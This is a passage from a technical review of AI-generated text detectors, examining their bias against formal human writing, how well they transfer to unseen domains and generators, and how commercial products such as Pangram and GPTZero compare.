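Smirnov concludes that the bias cannot be removed without giving up transfer, and supports this with a proof about detectors that judge a text only by its position on the axis. Let δ be the total variation distance between machine texts and formal human texts on that axis. This is the largest difference that any rule based on the axis could produce between the shares of the two groups it flags. It follows that

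$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\le\delta$$

If δ is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of machine texts must flag at least 60% of formal human texts, whatever its threshold.

The proof is sound, but it covers only detectors that use this axis alone. In Smirnov's measurements, one direction was enough to reproduce detection on familiar sources, but unfamiliar sources required three to ten. The single-axis assumption is therefore least accurate for unfamiliar sources, which are the ones the conclusion is about. Smirnov acknowledges that no theorem shows that every method of removing typicality must harm transfer, so the broader impossibility claim is based on the failure of the remedies tried so far.

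Adding a few dozen formal human texts to a probe's training data removed its bias against such writing for all three encoders tested, without worsening its performance on text from new generators. But correcting the bias for one group of writers could increase it for another, so the labelled data would have to cover every group. With a new threshold, a much larger detector built on Llama-3-8B reduced its false positive rate on newspaper articles from 61% to 16% and still detected 90% of machine texts.

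Better calibration can also reduce false positives overall. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that focusing training and calibration on the most machine-like scores lowered the false positive rate from about 1% to 0.25% at a true positive rate of 90%. However, a lower overall rate may not help formal writers if they make up only a small part of the test data.

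### Scores that do not penalise formal writing

Some unsupervised detectors already avoid the bias against formal writing. Smirnov measured how often each score ranked a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one. A value of 0.5 means no preference, and higher values indicate the bias.

| Score | Formal text ranked as more machine-like |
|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.907 |
| Share of tokens that were the model's first choice | 0.870 |
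| Log-likelihood | 0.675 |
| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

The first three scores measure predictability alone. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars correct for what a model expects, so formal prose does not count as machine-written merely for being easy to predict. Smirnov explains the difference through the likelihood ratio, the best possible test when both probabilities are known:

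$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{machine})}{p(x\mid\text{human})}$$

Log-likelihood approximates only the numerator of the ratio between a text's probability under machine writing and its probability under human writing. A polished essay that is likely under both therefore looks machine-written, even though its ratio may be close to 1. When Smirnov gradually added an estimate of the denominator to the score, the tendency to flag formal over informal writing fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

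According to Smirnov, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT trade some ability to detect new generators for fairness. In one test at the same false positive rate, Binoculars caught 15.9% of machine texts, while a supervised detector caught 96.6%. But in another, the probe with 25 labels per class only matched the two scores on new generators, even though it had a higher AUROC than the fully trained encoder. On those generators, the two scores detected machine text well and showed no bias against formal writing, which contradicts the claim that no detector can do both.

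However, how well the combination works depends on the generator. The Waterloo thesis found that Binoculars failed on text from newer OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both scores did slightly worse than guessing on text from the recent open models that Tang and colleagues tested.

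## Whether more varied training data removes the trade-off

Adding a few dozen formal texts to a probe's training data stopped it from over-flagging formal prose. Adding many more kinds of text might remove the trade-off between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text. If the trade-off comes from narrow training sets, a supervised detector trained on enough domains and generators could be the most accurate on both.

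Training on labelled texts from a domain helps a detector in that domain because the domain is no longer new to it. A stronger claim is that varied training data also helps in domains missing from training, because a clue that works on news, recipes and essays is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset. Testing this claim requires domains that were left out of the training data.

### Familiar and left-out domains in M4GT-Bench

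*M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) added student essays to M4 and set detectors a harder task than usual, identifying each text's author from seven options (a person or one of six generators). RoBERTa was 97.0% accurate when the training and test texts came from the same six domains. The table shows its accuracy when the training data excluded the test domain. Random guessing would be 14% accurate if the seven options were equally common.

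| Domain left out of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student essays | 78.3% |
| Reddit | 74.5% |
| Peer reviews | 69.5% |
| WikiHow | 68.4% |
| Wikipedia | 51.9% |
| arXiv abstracts | 36.6% |

The 97.0% came from a test with no new domains, so it is not evidence that varied training solves the problem of new domains. Every detector in the table had trained on five other domains, which were too few for this task. Telling human from machine text is easier, and in Plyler and colleagues' test of that task on the same collection, RoBERTa's AUROC on unseen domains averaged 0.882.

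Wang and colleagues also trained detectors to tell human from machine text, leaving one generator out of the training data each time. RoBERTa's accuracy was 99.3% when trained on every generator, but fell to between 60.3% and 83.0% when one was left out. It detected all of GPT-4's texts without having trained on any, but its precision of 70.8% implies that it also flagged about 41% of the human texts as machine-written.

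Those human texts came from familiar domains, so the missing generator cannot fully explain the false positives. The researchers had added about 51,000 human texts to balance the classes, and had removed stray line breaks and similar artefacts from them. If RoBERTa had learned to associate such artefacts with human authors, it would have classified the cleaned texts as machine-written.

### New generators and new domains in Chinese

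In *C-ReD*, Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of shift separately on Chinese news, forum answers, film reviews, exam essays and academic papers. For new generators, they fine-tuned two existing detectors on text from seven models, then tested them on those seven plus Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fine-tuning greatly improved detection of all nine, and only a small gap remained between familiar and unfamiliar generators.

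The low starting point makes the improvement look larger than it is. One of the two detectors was a RoBERTa that OpenAI had trained in 2019 on GPT-2 output. Before fine-tuning, its larger version had an average AUROC of 0.406 on academic writing, while LAPD, an unsupervised score by some of the same researchers, had 0.915. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa surpassed LAPD, with 0.987 on GPT-4o's academic texts and 0.991 on Qwen2.5's, but both generators were in its training data.

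To test transfer to new domains, Qing and colleagues kept the generator fixed and trained detectors on one domain at a time. Each detector did best on its own domain, and its performance on the others varied. Training on forum answers often transferred better than training on film reviews. In *C-HAT-Bench*, however, Chinese questions and answers were a weaker training source than news, and a detector trained on them was only 61.8% accurate on legal texts. These results make it hard to predict which domains a varied training set most needs.

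*C-ReD* also trained detectors on its forum answers alone and tested them on M4's Chinese questions and answers. The larger RoBERTa's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.889 on ChatGPT's text and from 0.399 to 0.745 on davinci-003's. The smaller RoBERTa hardly improved on davinci-003's text, from 0.635 to 0.647. The researchers call this robust generalisation, but training and testing used the same genre, so the result mainly concerns new generators and a new source.

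### Pooling public datasets

The group that had added 30 measured features to an encoder later trained one on much more varied English data. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 1.55 million texts from HC3 PLUS, M4, MAGE and RAID with two small sets of their own, which include text from newer generators such as GPT-4o. They compared their detector with every downloadable detector on RAID's public leaderboard.

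The table shows four of the results. The first three columns give balanced accuracy at a threshold set once on validation texts. The last column gives the TPR on RAID at a 5% FPR.

| Detector | HC3 PLUS, answers | HC3 PLUS, rewritten texts | MAGE | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-ConPara | 99.7% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| MELD | 94.6% | 66.9% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| ADAL | 59.9% | 44.9% | 61.2% | 96.3% |
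| SuperAnnotate | 99.0% | 56.3% | 60.0% | 64.9% |

ADAL does well on RAID and little better than guessing elsewhere, as one would expect if narrow training causes the trade-off. The pooled detector avoids such failures. However, part of its training data came from HC3 PLUS and MAGE, so it was tested on new texts from familiar sources, as Mady and colleagues acknowledge. Like CLAID's mixed-domain test, this is weak evidence of how well a detector would do on a collection it has never seen. They also report a TPR of 93.6% at a 1% FPR on M4GT-Bench, which they left out of training, but most of its domains and generators come from M4 and so were also familiar to the detector.

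A larger training set is not necessarily more varied. When the researchers used all of RAID's training texts instead of a sample, the TPR at a 1% FPR rose from 96.6% to 97.1% on RAID but fell from 92.0% to 88.6% on MAGE. They conclude that the extra RAID texts reduced the detector's ability to generalise, but they trained each version only once. Three runs of another configuration, differing only in their random seeds, spanned 10.7 points on RAID by the same measure, so the 3.4-point drop on MAGE could be due to chance.

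Undoing some alterations to a text works better than training a detector on them. RAID includes texts in which look-alike letters replace ordinary ones or invisible characters separate the letters. At a 1% FPR, a detector trained without such texts caught 11.1% of those with look-alike letters and 1.1% of those with invisible characters. Training on altered texts raised these rates to 85.8% and 73.8%. Restoring the ordinary characters before running the detector raised both to 97.0%, the same as for unaltered text.

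The encoder matters as well as the data. With identical training texts, RoBERTa detected 87.1% of RAID's machine texts at a 5% FPR, compared with 99.0% for DeBERTa. Contrastive training on paraphrases did not improve the best version. The 30 measured features, which had helped the group's earlier detector, lowered the TPR on RAID in all four comparisons. In one of them, the TPR on poetry fell by 49.8 points.

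### Leaving out a whole dataset

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, ran the test that was missing for the pooled detector. They first showed that a plain fine-tuned RoBERTa does about as well as several specialised detectors when trained on the same data. On FAID's unseen essays, for example, it was 72.7% accurate, compared with 62.8% for FAID's own contrastive detector, even though the RoBERTa was trained on only the English part of the data. The reported gains of specialised detectors may therefore come more from training data than from design, since their developers often compared them with OpenAI's 2019 detector, which had not been trained on those data.

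They then trained RoBERTa on three of four datasets and tested it on the fourth. The datasets were FAID, MAGE, MIRAGE and a collection of peer reviews from Intel's research labs. The table gives the AUROC, and its last column shows the best result from three ways of mixing the datasets.

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Best single other dataset | Three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
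| Peer reviews | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.610 |

Pooling the training datasets was about as good as using the best single one on peer reviews and MAGE, better on MIRAGE and much worse on FAID. It spares the user from guessing which dataset will transfer, and a wrong guess can matter: on FAID, the three candidates ranged from 0.718 to 0.920. But except on peer reviews, the pooled detector did far worse than one trained on the test dataset. On MAGE it also did worse than OpenAI's old detector (AUROC 0.725), probably because some of MAGE's generators date from the same period as GPT-2.

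The most varied single dataset, MAGE, was not the best training source either. MAGE has 437,000 texts, while the MIRAGE detector trained on only 500 human texts and GPT-3.5's polished versions of them. The MIRAGE detector still transferred better to peer reviews (0.995 against 0.931) and to FAID (0.920 against 0.718). FAID also includes human drafts polished by a model, so training on a similar kind of machine text may have mattered more than variety.

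Training on MAGE worked much better for HC3. The detector caught an average of 89.6% of ChatGPT's texts across five kinds of questions and answers at a 1% FPR, with 97.2% on finance and 82.0% on medicine. MAGE contains answers from the Reddit forum that supplies most of HC3, but it has no finance or medical section, so the results on those two subjects are fair evidence that a varied training set can help with new subjects.

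Shen and colleagues conclude that adding source data does not close the gap, and their results support this for the mixtures they tried. They did not measure how accuracy changes as the number of domains grows, so a much broader collection might do better than three datasets.

In another experiment, the detector was trained on nine of MAGE's domains and tested on the tenth. The average AUROC was 0.934, but the detector gave 60.4% of human texts from the new domains a machine probability of at least 0.95. The AUROC stayed high because most machine texts scored even closer to 1. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR in each domain, the detector caught 58.8% of machine texts, ranging from 27.4% on XSum's news texts to 86.6% on Change My View.

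### Ten labelled texts, or none

If a varied training set still leaves gaps, a few texts from the new domain might fill them. Shen and colleagues trained a second detector on the nine familiar domains so that it could adapt quickly, then adjusted it with ten human and ten machine texts from the tenth. Adaptation alone raised the average TPR at a 1% FPR from 58.8% to 62.5%. Combining both detectors raised it to 69.0%. The combined score is

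$$\hat p=w\,p_{\text{original}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{adapted}},\qquad w=2\,\lvert p_{\text{original}}-0.5\rvert$$

The original detector gets more weight when it is more confident. Suppose it gives two texts a probability of 0.99 each, while the adapted detector gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The weight is 0.98, and the combined scores are 0.974 and 0.988. The adapted detector therefore separates texts that the original scored the same, which improves the ranking.

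The combination hardly changes the classifications at an ordinary threshold such as 0.5. Whenever the original probability is at least 0.95, the formula gives at least 0.855, whatever the adapted detector's output. The combination would therefore still flag all the human texts that the original detector had confidently misclassified, so the user also needs a new threshold. The researchers write that the combination improves on the original in all ten domains, but on Reddit answers its TPR fell from 66.2% to 63.6%.

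On HC3, adaptation alone lowered the TPR from 89.6% to 86.0%, and using 5, 20 or 50 examples per class instead of 10 made almost no difference. Training linear probes may be a better use of a small sample, since they can come close to their best in-domain results with fewer than 100 labelled texts.

DP-Net, which Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Kill two birds with one stone*, introduced, imitates variety without any new texts. It works on RoBERTa's vectors as follows:

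1. An encoder turns the text into vectors, and DP-Net adds random noise to a copy of them.
2. The detector classifies the original and the noisy copy. Training penalises errors on both, as well as any distance between the two resulting representations.
3. A reinforcement-learning program keeps changing the mean and variance of the noise during training, with a higher reward when the training loss is lower.

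The noise is meant to shift the vectors much as a new domain would, so that the detector learns to ignore small shifts. Changing the noise during training seems to be essential. DP-Net averaged 89.4% over four test sets, compared with 74.4% with fixed noise and 77.1% when the program chose one setting at the start and kept it.

Zhou and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts from M4 and tested on seven other combinations of domain and generator. The table gives accuracy.

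| Test texts | RoBERTa | Fast-DetectGPT | DP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHow, ChatGPT | 54.9% | 79.9% | 66.6% |
| Wikipedia, ChatGPT | 53.9% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Reddit, ChatGPT | 51.9% | 91.9% | 89.6% |
| Reddit, davinci-003 | 51.9% | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| Peer reviews, davinci-003 | 47.3% | 97.1% | 77.6% |
| arXiv, davinci-003 | 98.0% | 36.0% | 89.5% |
| arXiv, Flan-T5 | 99.8% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

DP-Net's published average over seven unseen domains is 86.10%, compared with 80.55% for Fast-DetectGPT. Two of the seven are arXiv abstracts by other generators, so only five tests involve a new domain. On those five, Fast-DetectGPT averages 89.3% and DP-Net 83.5%. DP-Net leads overall because Fast-DetectGPT did worse than guessing on the arXiv abstracts by davinci-003. The 86.10% also uses a peer-review figure of 82.4% from another of the researchers' experiments, which is higher than the one in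 the table. With the table's figure, DP-Net averages 85.4%.

The noise appears to make DP-Net more accurate in new domains but less accurate in the familiar one. On arXiv abstracts, it was about nine points less accurate than plain RoBERTa with both new generators. Its advantage in new domains is harder to judge because the RoBERTa baseline was suspiciously weak. In the original M4 tests, RoBERTa trained on the same kind of abstracts was 95.9% accurate on ChatGPT's Reddit answers, compared with 51.9% in the DP-Net tests.

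### Commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors can collect far more text than most academic groups, so their products may be the closest available test of very broad training. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of these products, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, along with an open RoBERTa detector. The test set included 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching passage for every human one.

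The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over the 24 combinations of genre and generator.

| Detector | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| GPTZero | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| RoBERTa | 0.396 | 0.785 |

Pangram's rates of false positives and misses were close to zero on medium and long passages. The technology site The Decoder reports that its error rates on short reviews were mostly below 1%, and that the highest was 2%, the share of Gemini-written restaurant reviews it missed. GPTZero and OriginalityAI had false positive rates of 1% or less on longer texts. Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, reports that all three detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words. Pangram did best on these passages and on text from StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites machine text to evade detection.

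Jabarian said in Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research* that RoBERTa's false positive rate ranged from 30% to 78%. That RoBERTa was trained on GPT-2's output, so its results are not a fair measure of open detectors in general. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a detector of the same kind had AUROCs between 0.459 and 0.725 on four datasets, while RoBERTas trained on those datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.976. Much of commercial detectors' lead may therefore come from newer and broader training data, which would be consistent with the case for varied data.

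Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors at FPR limits that an institution might set. At a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram still detected machine text well. Novels are the only genre with enough human texts in the corpus to confirm such a low rate. If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true FPR could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is 3% for the 100 restaurant reviews and 0.3% for the 1,000 novel excerpts. Confirming 0.5% takes about 600 texts.

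It is unknown whether any of these genres was new to the detectors, because the vendors keep their training data private. The human passages came from well-known public collections, including Yelp and Amazon reviews, Project Gutenberg novels and a news archive, so a vendor could have trained on the same collections or even the same passages. The results are strong evidence that these products work on common genres, but they do not show whether broad training also helps in domains it does not cover. The vendors also keep their default thresholds private, and the researchers computed one set of error rates with thresholds optimised on the test texts, which favours every detector.

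Epoch AI, a research group, avoided that advantage by using each product's own verdict at its default setting. Its 495 human passages came from 99 bloggers, novelists and scientists writing before ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Each missed at most 0.7% of machine texts written from simple prompts, but they missed far more when the generator had samples of an author's writing to imitate. In this kind of shift, the style moves towards that of a particular person, while the topic and genre can stay the same.

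It is still unclear how well broadly trained detectors handle generators released in the second half of 2026. *C-ReD*, Shen and colleagues, and Jabarian and Imas all used models from 2025 or earlier. El Attar and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, but did not test commercial products on it.

Writers still dispute detectors' verdicts. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes ghostwriter Sally McGraw, whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged a writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it all herself, and the client says the flags were not the deciding factor. The article also covers a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers. Pangram was the most consistent. It detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine text and in 37 of 40 machine drafts that a person had rewritten. Its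 chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that it can make mistakes, particularly on short texts.

Such cases can occur even when error rates are very low. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Its editor does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have flagged an average of five or six human-written submissions a month.
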